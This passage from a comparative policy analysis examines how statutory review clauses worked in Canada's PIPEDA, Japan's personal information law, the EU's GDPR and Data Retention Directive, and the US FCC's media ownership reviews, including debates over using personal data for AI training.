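| 2016 | The same committee began hearings in February 2017 and reported in early 2018 |
| 2021 | No sign of a review |
| 2026 | No sign of a review |

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics acknowledged the missed review in its 2018 report, *Towards Privacy by Design*. The committee had heard a great deal about PIPEDA during its 2012 study of social media and privacy, but had said at the time that the study was not a legislative review.

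It is unclear whether the 2018 report was a statutory review. The committee held 16 public meetings and heard 68 witnesses on the whole privacy part of the Act, which is the scope section 29 requires. But it reported under its general mandate in the House's standing orders, and the report refers to PIPEDA's "next statutory review" as still to come. On a strict count, Canada has held one statutory review out of five. This section counts the 2018 inquiry as a review because it had that scope, which brings the total to two out of five.

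### Eight years to the Digital Privacy Act

The government answered the 2007 report within five months but took three years to introduce a bill. Bill C-29 would have required companies to report data breaches, defined valid consent and added new exceptions to the consent rules. It died when Parliament was dissolved in March 2011, and the government reintroduced it that September as C-12. The Canadian law professor Geist (2011) wrote that the first review had led "after considerable delay" to C-12, which was "currently languishing". The House had still not debated the bill when the government prorogued Parliament in September 2013, ending the session and the bills in it.

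The Digital Privacy Act received royal assent in June 2015, 97 months after the committee's report. The slowest of the Western Australian committee reviews had a shorter average wait, at 88 months. The Act's rules on data breaches could not take effect until the government made regulations, which it had not done by the time the committee reported again in 2018.

The Act is partly a result of the review, because it reused some of C-12's provisions. But by 2015, other people had also been pressing for changes. The committee thought the Act also followed up on evidence from its social media study and on a 2013 paper by Jennifer Stoddart, then the Privacy Commissioner. Stoddart had asked for the power to make enforceable agreements with companies, and the Act provided for such agreements. Eight years after the 2007 report, it is difficult to say which of these changes Parliament would have made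 without it.

### Orders and fines: a recommendation still waiting

Recommendation 15, the most important proposal in the 2018 report, would have given the Commissioner power to make orders and impose fines, with the UK system as the model. Stoddart had already suggested both powers in 2013, and the House had defeated an opposition member's bill on order-making powers in January 2014.

Daniel Therrien, Stoddart's successor, told the committee that companies would take his office more seriously if it could issue orders. Chantal Bernier, a former acting commissioner, wanted fines only for companies that had been negligent. She argued that fines would be fairer to businesses that had paid for good privacy protection, because negligent competitors would no longer save money by doing without it. The life insurance industry preferred to keep the Commissioner as an ombudsman who persuades and mediates,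 and one privacy lawyer warned that heavy sanctions could discourage innovation.

Krista Campbell, an official at the department responsible for PIPEDA, told the committee that companies might find it harder to talk openly with a regulator that could also issue orders against them. She thought the government would need a "holistic review" of the Commissioner's office and the Act before deciding on new powers. The department that would have to write the bill therefore wanted another review while the committee was still conducting its own.

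The first bill containing these powers, C-11, came almost three years later. It would have let the Commissioner make orders and a new tribunal impose penalties. Its successor, C-27, kept this arrangement.

| Bill | Introduced | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| C-11 | November 2020 | Died on 15 August 2021, when the government called an election |
| C-27 | June 2022 | Reached committee study, then died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued |
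| C-36 | 15 June 2026 | At second reading in the House of Commons |

Gowling WLG, a law firm, counts C-36 as the government's third attempt since 2020 to overhaul the private-sector rules. C-27 was the most ambitious of the three. According to The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, C-27 combined the privacy reform with a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which gave members of Parliament a second large subject to debate. C-36 does not include an AI law.

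C-36 would create most of the powers proposed in Recommendation 15, but would give them to a different regulator. BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* reported that a new Canadian Digital Safety Commission would take over regulation of private-sector privacy from the Commissioner. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for serious offences.

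The bill had made little progress by the autumn. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the coming session would determine whether it passed, and the Parliament of Canada's latest record still lists it at second reading. If it passes, the 2018 review will deserve only limited credit. The Government of Canada (2026) argued when it introduced the bill that the existing law was more than 25 years old and predated deepfakes and large-scale AI. Canada also has a trade reason to act, since the EU periodically reassesses whether Canadian law protects Europeans' data well enough for companies to send it there freely.

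One of the earlier replacement bills would have kept the required review by a parliamentary committee, according to the bill's table of contents on the Parliament of Canada website, even though Parliament had often ignored that requirement.

### Japan's three-year review

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information dates from 2003. When the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act in 2015, it also told the government to review the law every three years and take whatever measures it found necessary. The first review led to an amendment in 2020. Article 10 of that amendment's supplementary provisions repeats the instruction and was the legal basis for the second review, according to the Miyake law firm's guide to the 2026 amendment, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026).

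Japan has also amended its privacy law outside this cycle. A 2021 amendment, passed between the two reviews, brought local governments under the national rules from April 2023.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the law, ran the second review and set out its timetable in a January 2026 reform plan, 個人情報保護委員会's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026). The review began in November 2023, well before the 2020 amendment had been fully in force for three years. After hearing from industry and other groups, the commission published interim findings in June 2024 and invited public comment. It then asked an expert panel to examine the two most disputed ideas, fines and lawsuits by consumer groups. More papers and consultations followed in 2025.

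The review took longer than expected (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but the last steps were quick. The Commission published its plan on 9 January 2026, the Cabinet sent a bill to the Diet on 7 April, and the upper house passed it on 10 July. Most of the new Act is due to take effect within two years of its promulgation on 17 July. In February, before the bill existed, the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura used the timing of earlier bills to predict that the Diet would pass it in June or July (板倉 (2026), in *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状*), a method that would not have worked for a Canadian privacy bill.

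### Consent for AI development

The new Act makes some uses of data easier and increases the penalties for abuse. The main dispute in the Diet was over an exemption from the consent requirement for using data to produce statistics, according to the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe's account of the debates, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (渡邉, 2026). The exemption also covers AI development that can be classed as producing statistics.

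A company normally needs a person's consent before it gives their data to another company. The Commission reasoned that making statistics poses little risk because they describe groups and can no longer be linked to a particular person. To share data without consent under its proposal, both companies would have to publish who they were and what they planned to do, and agree in writing that the data was only for statistics. The recipient could not use it for anything else or pass it on.

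The problem is that the recipient holds identifiable records while it does the work. Watanabe notes that the exemption covers even sensitive information such as medical histories with names and addresses attached. So a hospital could, in principle, give patient records to an AI developer without asking the patients.

The Commission had gathered views on this from eight experts and 22 organisations. 個人情報保護委員会's *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2025) summarises them without naming who held which view. One respondent said industry had long awaited the proposal, and another wanted nearly all AI development, including generative AI, to qualify. Others thought the proposal was premature. One said it would be extremely dangerous to let companies pass sensitive data to each other merely because they had published a notice, and feared that patients would stop trusting their doctors. Another pointed out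 that a generative AI system might reveal private facts about someone in its answers, which would undermine the assumption that the output contains only general patterns.

The bill passed both houses with some opposition support. In May, the Democratic Party for the People joined the ruling parties in voting for it in the lower house, while two other opposition parties voted against it (Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* (2026)). In the upper house, another opposition party, Team Mirai, also backed it (Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026)).

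### Fines enacted, group lawsuits shelved

Japan's counterpart to Canada's Recommendation 15 was a proposal to introduce administrative fines. The Commission considered fines in its first review but put them off. This time, its expert panel discussed them at seven meetings in the second half of 2024 without settling the question, and in March 2025 the Commission said only that discussion should continue. Its January 2026 plan adopted fines, and PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) confirms that the new Act includes them.

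The plan made the fines very narrow. The Commission could impose one only if:

- a business profited from one of five kinds of violation, such as obtaining data by deception or misusing data received under the statistics exemption
- it had not taken reasonable care to prevent the violation
- more than 1,000 people's data was involved
- the harm to those people's rights was more than minor.

The fine would equal what the business gained from the violation. This is a weak deterrent, because a company that is caught ends up roughly as well off as if it had obeyed the law, and one that isn't caught keeps the profit. Bad publicity and the plan's higher criminal penalties may add some deterrence. The Canadian bill would go much further by tying the maximum penalty to global revenue, regardless of how little the company gained.

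The same expert panel had also considered letting approved consumer organisations sue to stop violations and recover compensation for the people affected. The Commission had proposed the idea itself, but left it out of the reform in its January plan. It said it still had to work out how such lawsuits, which belong to consumer law, would fit a statute meant to protect individual rights. It also cited the state of cooperation among the groups involved.

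Several respondents had argued that the Commission should keep these measures together, because people could safely lose the right to refuse consent only if fines and group lawsuits existed to punish and remedy abuses. The Diet enacted the exemption with a limited version of the fines and no group lawsuits, so supporters of the package got much less protection than they had asked for.

The fines are the amendment in this case most clearly attributable to the review cycle. The Cabinet wanted easier access to data for its own reasons, and its AI plan of December 2025 called for the change to the consent rules, so a bill on consent was likely even without the three-year review. Fines had less support and had already failed once. The cycle gave the Commission a fixed occasion to propose them again, and the demand for relaxed consent rules gave it something to offer in exchange. The proposal for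 group lawsuits may return in the same way at the next review.

### Why Japan's reviews reach the statute book

The best explanation is that Japan's reviewer can prepare a bill, while a Canadian committee can only recommend changes. In its January plan, the Commission said it would draft the legislation and negotiate with the groups affected, and the Cabinet approved the result three months later. In Canada, the responsible department decides whether it agrees with the committee, consults again and drafts the bill. Canadian officials also didn't depend on the committee to identify problems with the Act, because they had held their own informal consultations for a couple of years before the 2006 review, according to an official's testimony to the committee (transcript on openparliament.ca).

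Measuring from the end of each review exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because Japan's Commission negotiated with business groups and ministries before it published its final plan, while in Canada that work begins after the committee reports. The difference is still very large when measured from the start of the review to the passage of an Act. Japan took 32 months and Canada took more than eight years.

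Japan's high success rate is also partly due to how the Commission selects its proposals. It dropped the proposal to allow group lawsuits before it reached the bill, so the proposal never counted as a rejected recommendation. The Canadian committee had no reason to leave out ideas that the government disliked.

Having the regulator draft the changes was not enough by itself. The review by Japan's Commission dragged on through 2024 and early 2025, and in June 2025 the Cabinet adopted a policy of submitting a bill at an early date, as part of its plans for economic growth. This fits what van Voorst and Zwaan found at the European Commission, where officials acted on evaluations when the subject was a political priority. Japan's regulator had a draft policy ready when ministers became interested, whereas the Canadian committee's report was already several years old each time ministers there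 took up the subject.

A crowded parliamentary calendar explains much less, because Canadian governments can find time for a bill when they want it badly enough. Parliament had amended PIPEDA several times before the first review, mostly for public safety reasons after the attacks of September 2001. In December 2010, while C-29 was pending, it passed an anti-spam law that also amended PIPEDA. On 18 June 2026, three days after ministers introduced C-36, the House of Commons took a bill on police access to data through committee, report stage and third reading in a single day. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026) says that the detailed committee examination was limited to 30 minutes. Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* reports that the government had shut down debate to speed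 up the bill.

Minority government is a better explanation, but still a partial one. C-29, C-11 and C-27 all came from minority governments, which tend to have shorter and less predictable terms. C-29 died when the opposition brought down the government in 2011. But C-11 died in 2021 because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau chose to call an early election. He also ended C-27 by proroguing Parliament in January 2025, when he announced his resignation, though by then he was likely to lose a confidence vote.

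Majority governments did not do much better. A Conservative majority left C-12 undebated for two years before it passed the Digital Privacy Act. The Liberals had a majority when the committee reported in 2018 and introduced no replacement for PIPEDA before the 2019 election. An unstable Parliament can explain why bills died, but not why governments took about three years after each report to introduce a first bill.

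### The cost of letting the regulator review its own law

The Canadian committee had little power but a good deal of independence. It questioned witnesses in public, named them in its report and recommended powers that the responsible department was reluctant to give. Japan's Commission is legally independent of ministers, but it was reviewing a law it enforces, so it had an interest in its own powers. Its review began with its own account of how the 2020 amendment was working.

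The outcome fits that concern. The Commission kept the proposals that it would enforce itself, including fines and faster orders, and shelved the one that would have let consumer groups go to court without the Commission. An outside reviewer would have had less of a stake in the decision, though the Commission's stated reasons may be sincere, and business groups had urged caution about all the stricter measures.

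The Commission also oversees both the use and the supervision of personal information, and these two jobs can conflict. Its 2026 budget sheet, *個人情報の利活用及び監督に必要な経費* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026), puts both under a single programme. This reflects the law, which aims to protect individuals while taking account of how useful their data is. The Commission therefore already had both jobs when it weighed privacy against AI development, at a time when the Cabinet was pressing for more data use.

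One respondent to the Commission doubted that its consultations would properly reflect civil society's views, given how laws are made in Japan. The respondent urged the Commission to take care because it was meant to be independent. Another respondent called the inclusion of consumer groups an important change. Both could be right, since the consumer groups were heard at length but lost on the measure they cared about most.

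The Commission keeps its influence after the vote because the Act leaves many details to later orders and rules. The Commission's own rules will help determine which AI projects count as statistics and what companies must publish before they share data. It was already outlining these orders and rules in August 2026, according to a document listed on the e-Gov Data Portal. The upper and lower houses each attached a 14-point resolution to the bill, and the Miyake law firm expects these to shape the rules strongly (三宅法律事務所's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026)), but such resolutions are not legally binding. Under the present arrangement, the Commission would also lead the next review of how well its rules have worked.

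## European Union: the Commission reviews its own data laws

The European Commission has reviewed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) twice, in 2020 and 2024, and proposed no change to its text either time. The first review contributed to a separate law on enforcement, which passed more than five years later. In November 2025, 16 months after the second review, the Commission proposed rewriting parts of the GDPR, largely to reduce costs for business.

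### What Article 97 requires

Normally only the Commission can propose a new EU law or an amendment to an existing one. The European Parliament and the Council, which pass the laws, can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can decline if it gives reasons. When a law requires the Commission to review it, the Commission has to judge rules that it first drafted, and the legislators usually can't act on the findings until the Commission makes a proposal.

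The GDPR governs how organisations use personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 97 required the Commission to publish a report on it by 25 May 2020, and requires another every four years. The Commission must pay particular attention to data transfers outside the EU and to cooperation between national regulators. It must also propose amendments "if necessary", but the Commission itself decides whether they are.

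### Two reports and one long delay

The European Commission's *Reports on the application of the GDPR* (2024) dates the first report to 24 June 2020 and the second to 25 July 2024, so they were 30 and 61 days late. Both were fairly prompt compared with the late reviews in the European Court of Auditors' sample, which overran by just over a year on average.

But one part of the first review took far longer. Under the previous data protection law, the Commission had approved 11 countries and territories, including Canada and Switzerland, as safe destinations for Europeans' data. Article 97 required it to review those decisions too. In June 2020 it postponed that part of the review because the Court of Justice was about to rule on a related case. The ruling came three weeks later, but the Commission did not publish its findings until January 2024, more than three and a half years after the deadline.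 After negotiating extra safeguards with some of the 11, it concluded that all of them still offered enough protection.

The European Commission's first report, *Data protection as a pillar of citizens’ empowerment* (2020), said that several of the countries had modernised their privacy laws partly because they wanted to keep these decisions. If so, Article 97 may have helped to change laws abroad before it changed any in the EU.

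For both reports, the Commission drew on a written position from the Council, a contribution from the European Data Protection Board (which brings together the national regulators), and an expert group that included businesses, campaigners and academics. In 2020 it also had a letter from a European Parliament committee. In 2024 it also issued a public call for evidence and used a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency based on interviews with regulators. This evidence was good on how regulators were working but weaker on what the GDPR cost businesses. The Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) stated that small businesses doing low-risk processing "do not bear a substantial compliance burden", but gave no estimate of their costs.

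### Why the Commission left the text alone

In 2020 the Commission thought it "premature" to draw definite conclusions after two years. It promised only to explore whether two narrow amendments might be appropriate. One would have eased record-keeping for small businesses whose data use was low-risk. The other would have set a common age at which children can consent to online services using their data.

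The actions the Commission listed in 2024 included neither idea, nor any other amendment to the GDPR. It thought simplified records based on regulators' templates would be enough for small businesses. The Commission believed the main problem was that national regulators interpreted the same rules differently. For example, regulators in three countries disagreed about the legal basis for using personal data in clinical trials. The Commission therefore asked for clearer guidance, more help for small businesses and more consistent enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* identified the same priorities.

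This diagnosis suited the Commission, because it put the blame on the regulators rather than on the text of the GDPR. But many of the businesses and groups the Commission consulted also said that the regulators' differing interpretations caused more fragmentation than the choices the GDPR leaves to national law.

### A law on cross-border enforcement

When a case affects people in several countries, the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU base leads the investigation. Regulators elsewhere can object to its draft decision, and the Board settles disputes they can't resolve. Because many large technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, the Irish regulator leads many of the biggest cases. By 2024 it had imposed €2.8 billion of the roughly €4.2 billion in GDPR fines.

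The Commission found in its first report that differences in national procedure were making these cases harder. Regulators had different rules on which complaints to accept, when to hear the company's side and how far to involve the person who complained. The Commission promised only to support the Board's discussions about procedure and did not recommend a new law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | The Commission describes the problem in its first report |
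| March 2021 | Parliament urges it to assess whether national procedures are hindering enforcement |
| October 2022 | The Board sends it a list of procedures that EU law could harmonise |
| July 2023 | The Commission proposes a regulation |
| June 2025 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal |
| November 2025 | They adopt the regulation |
| April 2027 | The regulation starts to apply, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) |

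Adoption came 65 months after the first report, a much shorter wait than for Canada's Digital Privacy Act.

The regulation sets common rules for accepting complaints and for hearing both sides. The lead regulator must give the other regulators an early summary of the key issues, so they can disagree before it drafts a decision. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, the legislators added deadlines for draft decisions and a simpler alternative to the full procedure. The regulation does not change people's rights or companies' duties under the GDPR.

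The Commission's 2023 proposal came partly from the review. *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)348*, reproduced by EU Monitor (2023), cites the 2020 report as one of the proposal's sources, and the problems the proposal addresses closely match those in the report. But much of the detail came from the regulators, since the proposal dealt with most of the issues on the Board's list. The Commission had also learned from eight binding decisions in disputes between regulators, all made after the first report. The review documented the problem early, but pressure for a law would probably have built up without it.

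### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. A companion bill covered the AI Act. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists changes to the definition of personal data and to the rules on access requests, data breaches and automated decisions. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, describes a clause that would expressly let companies rely on their "legitimate interest", rather than consent, to train AI models on personal data.

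Most of these subjects also came up in the 2024 report, but the Commission dealt with them very differently there.

| Change proposed in 2025 | The Commission's position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Narrow the definition, so that data would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the people concerned | The Board should finish its guidelines on anonymised and pseudonymised data |
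| Confirm that legitimate interest can cover AI training | The Board should finish its guidelines on legitimate interest |
| Let organisations refuse some access requests made for reasons unrelated to data protection | Organisations found such requests difficult, but the Court of Justice had ruled that people need not give a reason |
| Require companies to report only high-risk data breaches to regulators | No action proposed |
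| Clarify when companies may make fully automated decisions | Some of those consulted disliked the regulators' interpretation, but the Commission proposed no action |
| Move rules on cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR | The Commission would reflect on a stalled bill on electronic privacy and its relationship with the GDPR |

The review had recorded many of the complaints behind the Omnibus, but in 2024 the Commission usually proposed better guidance in response. Only the cookie proposal followed from something the Commission had said it would reconsider.

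### Competitiveness, not the review

A Court of Justice ruling in September 2025 did give the Commission one new legal reason to revisit the definition of personal data. The ruling dealt with when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, count as personal for an organisation that receives them. But the EU's data protection authorities objected, in the joint opinion that Addleshaw Goddard summarises, that the Commission's wording would narrow the definition further than the case law did. They also considered the AI training clause unnecessary, because the Board had already confirmed that companies could rely on legitimate interest.

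The bigger change since July 2024 was political. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness, and a new Commission took office that December. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) traces the Omnibus to Draghi's warning that complex EU laws were holding back innovation and growth, and says that lowering administrative costs is a core objective. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) begins its explanation of the bill with the Commission's policy paper on "A simpler and faster Europe".

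An earlier bill shows the same shift. In 2020 the Commission wrote that exemptions based on size "would not be appropriate", because a company's size does not show how risky its use of data is. In May 2025 it proposed extending some reliefs for small businesses to somewhat larger companies, which the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) calls small mid-caps. The GDPR already exempted organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records of their data processing, under strict conditions. The bill would have raised the limit to 750 and required organisations below it to keep records only for high-risk processing.

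The competitiveness agenda was therefore the main reason for the Omnibus. If the Omnibus's changes to the GDPR become law, they will not be attributable to the 2024 review, because the Commission did not recommend them in that review. The review may still have helped officials choose which complaints to address.

The Commission also announced a "fitness check" of the EU's digital rules in the same package, so it proposed amendments before assessing how the rules worked together. It presented the amendments as technical, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, replied that some were substantial policy choices that needed a full legislative proposal and proper democratic debate. EDRi has the better argument on the definition of personal data, because that definition determines when the GDPR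 applies.

### Where the Omnibus stands

In late October 2026, the Omnibus was not yet law, and Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a final text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the new definition of personal data and instead added wording on pseudonymisation. In Parliament, the committees on industry and civil liberties share responsibility for the bill, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the advocacy site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

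Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said its version would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). But Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification and had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

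Privacy campaigners objected for the opposite reason, even though the Council had dropped the most far-reaching change to the GDPR. The campaign group noyb, which brings complaints and lawsuits under the GDPR, saw "massive loopholes for AI" in the Council's text. Its article, *AI* (2026), describes the member states as having "passed" the change, although they had only agreed on a negotiating position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reported that the Council wanted to open up personal data for AI training and weaken data protection.

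### The Data Retention Directive

The Commission's review of an earlier law, the Data Retention Directive of 2006, found serious defects, but the Commission did not propose a remedy. The directive, whose annulment led to Britain's emergency law of 2014, set the period for keeping communications records at between six months and two years. Article 14 required the Commission to evaluate the directive by 15 September 2010 and consider whether it needed amending.

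The Commission published its evaluation in April 2011, seven months late. It called data retention a valuable tool for the police and courts, but found that member states were applying the directive very differently, allowing access to the records for different purposes and requiring companies to keep them for different lengths of time. The Commission acknowledged that the directive alone did not guarantee that companies and authorities would respect people's right to privacy when handling the data. By then, constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic had struck down the national laws that put the directive into effect.

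The Commission said it would propose a revision but never did, and it continued to enforce the directive. In 2012 it took Germany to the Court of Justice for not having a law that complied with the directive, and in 2013 the Court ordered Sweden to pay €3 million for adopting its law late. The Commission had a legal duty to enforce the directive while it remained in force, but that duty does not explain why it failed to propose a revision.

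On 8 April 2014, three years after the evaluation, the Court declared the whole directive invalid. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime, did not properly limit who could see the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first. These objections overlapped with the Commission's findings but went further, since the Commission had continued to defend the principle of retention. The cases came from courts in Ireland and Austria, and the Irish one had begun in 2006, so the evaluation did not prompt the challenge.

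An amendment in 2011 or 2012 might not have saved the directive, because the Court objected to the blanket retention of data and to the missing safeguards. But a proposal would have given Parliament and the Council a chance to limit access to the records before the Court struck the directive down.

### How well self-review works

The Commission knows more about the GDPR than almost any outside reviewer could. It attends the Board's meetings without a vote, takes part in many GDPR cases before the Court of Justice, and receives confidential information from regulators about large investigations. In 2020, this knowledge helped it describe the problems with cross-border enforcement, well before it proposed a law to deal with them.

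The Commission can also turn a finding into a bill without persuading another body to propose one. Japan's privacy regulator has a similar advantage, and its reviews led to amendments. But the same power lets the Commission block a change by not proposing one, as it did with data retention. Neither Article 97 nor Article 14 set a deadline for a proposal or let anyone else make one.

The simplest objection to self-review is that the Commission will defend its own law, and the evidence for this is mixed. In 2024 it judged the GDPR's text generously and criticised the regulators, but in 2025 it proposed substantial changes to the text. The Commission seems to defend a law while that suits its priorities and to propose changes when those priorities shift, which fits van Voorst and Zwaan's findings on political priority.

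An independent review in 2024 might have reached the same conclusions, but the Commission would have found it harder to pass off its change of course as a technical adjustment. It would have had to explain why it was departing from someone else's findings, which are harder to set aside than its own.

The next report is due by 25 May 2028. If Parliament and the Council pass the Omnibus in 2027, the Commission will have at most about a year's experience of the new rules by then. In 2020, it thought two years was too short to draw definite conclusions.

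## United States: review duties backed by courts and by expiry dates

Two American laws set a consequence for missing a review date. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fails to review its limits on media ownership, companies and campaigners can sue, and judges have twice pressed it to finish. Section 702, which governs surveillance of foreigners abroad, expires unless Congress renews it, and it expired in June 2026 because Congress could not agree on terms. Lawsuits and expiry dates forced decisions, but party control and bargaining shaped them more than any review's findings did.

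### A duty to repeal as well as review

The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecoms, and limits how many radio and television stations one company may own. Section 202(h) of the Telecommunications Act 1996 required it to review those limits every two years, and Congress changed the interval to four years in 2004. The FCC must decide whether each rule is still "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition" and must "repeal or modify" any that is not in the public interest, according to TV Tech's *FCC Sets Deadlines for 2022 Quadrennial Review*.

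The reviews cover rules that the FCC made under its delegated powers, not the Act itself, so the FCC can change a rule by a majority vote of its commissioners, without a bill or a government response. Most review clauses let recipients ignore a report, but section 202(h) obliges the FCC to act on its own conclusion. The FCC is also judging its own rules, much as the European Commission does when it reviews the GDPR.

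### Late in every cycle

| Review due | Finished | What the FCC decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Mid-2000 | Kept nearly all its rules | In 2002 a court struck down one rule and sent another back |
| 2000 | January 2001 | Made no major change | The next review began in 2002 |
| 2002 | June 2003 | Loosened several limits | A court suspended the changes and sent most of them back in 2004 |
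| 2006 | December 2007 | Loosened the ban on owning a newspaper and a station in the same area | A court struck down the change in 2011 because the FCC had given the public too little notice |
| 2010 | Merged into the 2014 review | None | None |
| 2014 | August 2016 | Kept most of its rules | A new majority reversed much of this in November 2017 |
| 2018 | December 2023 | Kept its rules and tightened one | A court struck down parts of the decision in July 2025 |
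| 2022 | Unfinished in early December 2026 | Vote due in December 2026 | |

The FCC did not finish any of these reviews in the year it was due, though it missed by only a few weeks in 2000. The section sets how often the FCC must review its rules but no deadline for finishing the reviews, so a more generous test is whether each review ended before the next was due. The 2010 and 2018 reviews fail that test too. The FCC opened the 2010 review in spring 2010 and took more than six years to decide it.

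Moving from two years to four did not make the FCC more punctual. The longest delays all came after the change.

### What courts did about the delays

Delay hurt both sides in the argument over media ownership. Broadcasters had to obey limits that the FCC had not re-examined. Campaigners, led by a group called the Prometheus Radio Project, wanted more stations owned by women and minorities, and were waiting for the FCC to define which small businesses should get help to buy them. Both complained to the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, which ruled in May 2016:

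- The campaigners wanted an order making the FCC settle its definition. The court agreed that the FCC had delayed unreasonably and sent the parties to mediation to fix a timetable.
- The broadcasters wanted the court to throw out the ownership rules altogether. It refused, because that would have been far too drastic a remedy for lateness.
- The court did cancel a 2014 rule that treated some joint advertising deals between stations as ownership. The FCC had extended its limits in this way without first deciding whether the limits themselves were still justified.

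The FCC finished the combined review less than three months later. Its chairman had already promised a draft by the end of June, so the ruling was probably not the only reason.

The next case is a clearer example of a court setting the date. In April 2023, when the 2018 review had been open for more than four years, the National Association of Broadcasters asked the federal appeals court in Washington for a writ of mandamus, which compels an official body to perform a legal duty. In September the court gave the FCC until 27 December to finish the review or explain why the court should not grant the request. The FCC released its decision on 26 December.

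An even split between Democrats and Republicans on the FCC could also explain part of that delay. The split lasted from January 2021 until September 2023, when a fifth commissioner gave the Democrats a majority. The FCC might have decided soon afterward anyway, but its decision came one day before the court's deadline, which suggests that the court at least determined the timing.

The broadcasters disliked the decision when it came. The FCC (2024) wrote that it had kept its existing rules with "minor modifications", one of which made a limit stricter. But the broadcasters could now challenge a final order on its merits, which they could not do until the FCC made a decision.

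### How closely courts looked at the decisions

A court that orders an agency to finish a review does not tell it what to conclude, but judges can later assess whether the agency's reasoning is sound. Two such rulings, both on media ownership, reached very different results.

The first concerned the changes of November 2017, when the FCC's Republican majority repealed the ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area, repealed a similar rule on radio and television, and loosened the limit on owning local television stations. The majority used the record of the review that a Democratic majority had closed 15 months earlier by keeping those rules. The Third Circuit struck the changes down in 2019 because the FCC had not properly considered their effect on ownership by women and minorities. The FCC then had to restore the old rules, as Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates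 2016 Quadrennial Media Ownership Rules* reported.

In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*. The justices accepted that the FCC had little data on who owned stations, but found that it could reasonably conclude from that data that the changes were unlikely to do harm. They also held that the law did not require the FCC to commission its own studies. The FCC can therefore satisfy section 202(h) with limited evidence, provided it considers that evidence and reasonably explains its decision.

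The second ruling, *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* (Shepherd, 2025), came from the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest. It reviewed the FCC's December 2023 decision to retain all its rules and tighten one. The court left the radio limits in place but struck down the rule against owning two of the four most-watched television stations in a local market, because the FCC had not justified keeping it. The court gave the FCC 90 days to provide a better explanation. It also cancelled the tightening, because it read section 202(h) as letting the FCC loosen rules in these reviews but not tighten them.

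The Eighth Circuit examined the evidence closely, so courts can do more than enforce a deadline. Under its reading of the law, however, the FCC can loosen ownership rules in the review but not tighten them. If the FCC found that too few companies owned too many stations, it would have to start a separate proceeding to address that.

### The review that is still open

The FCC opened its 2022 review on 22 December 2022 and took the next formal step on 30 September 2025, when it issued a notice asking for comments on possible changes (FCC, 2025). Its chairman, Brendan Carr, then proposed an order for the commissioners to vote on in December 2026. If they approve it, the review will have taken four years and will end just as the next one falls due.

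The draft would turn fixed limits into starting points. One company may now own up to eight radio stations in a market with at least 45, at most five of them AM and at most five FM (Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules*). Under the draft, an owner could choose its own mix of AM and FM and could ask to exceed the limit. TALKERS's *FCC to Vote on Loosening Radio Ownership Caps* (2026) reports that the FCC would decide such requests case by case. For local television, the FCC would stop formally defining the market in which stations compete and would consider other platforms as well as broadcasters (Butts (2026), in *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions*).

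Since 2003, the FCC's decisions have followed the party in control. Republican majorities loosened the rules in 2003, 2007 and 2017, and Democratic majorities mostly kept them in 2016 and 2023. Carr, a Republican, now wants to loosen them again. The clearest example is from 2016 and 2017, when two majorities drew on the same review and reached opposite results, so the evidence in it cannot have settled the matter.

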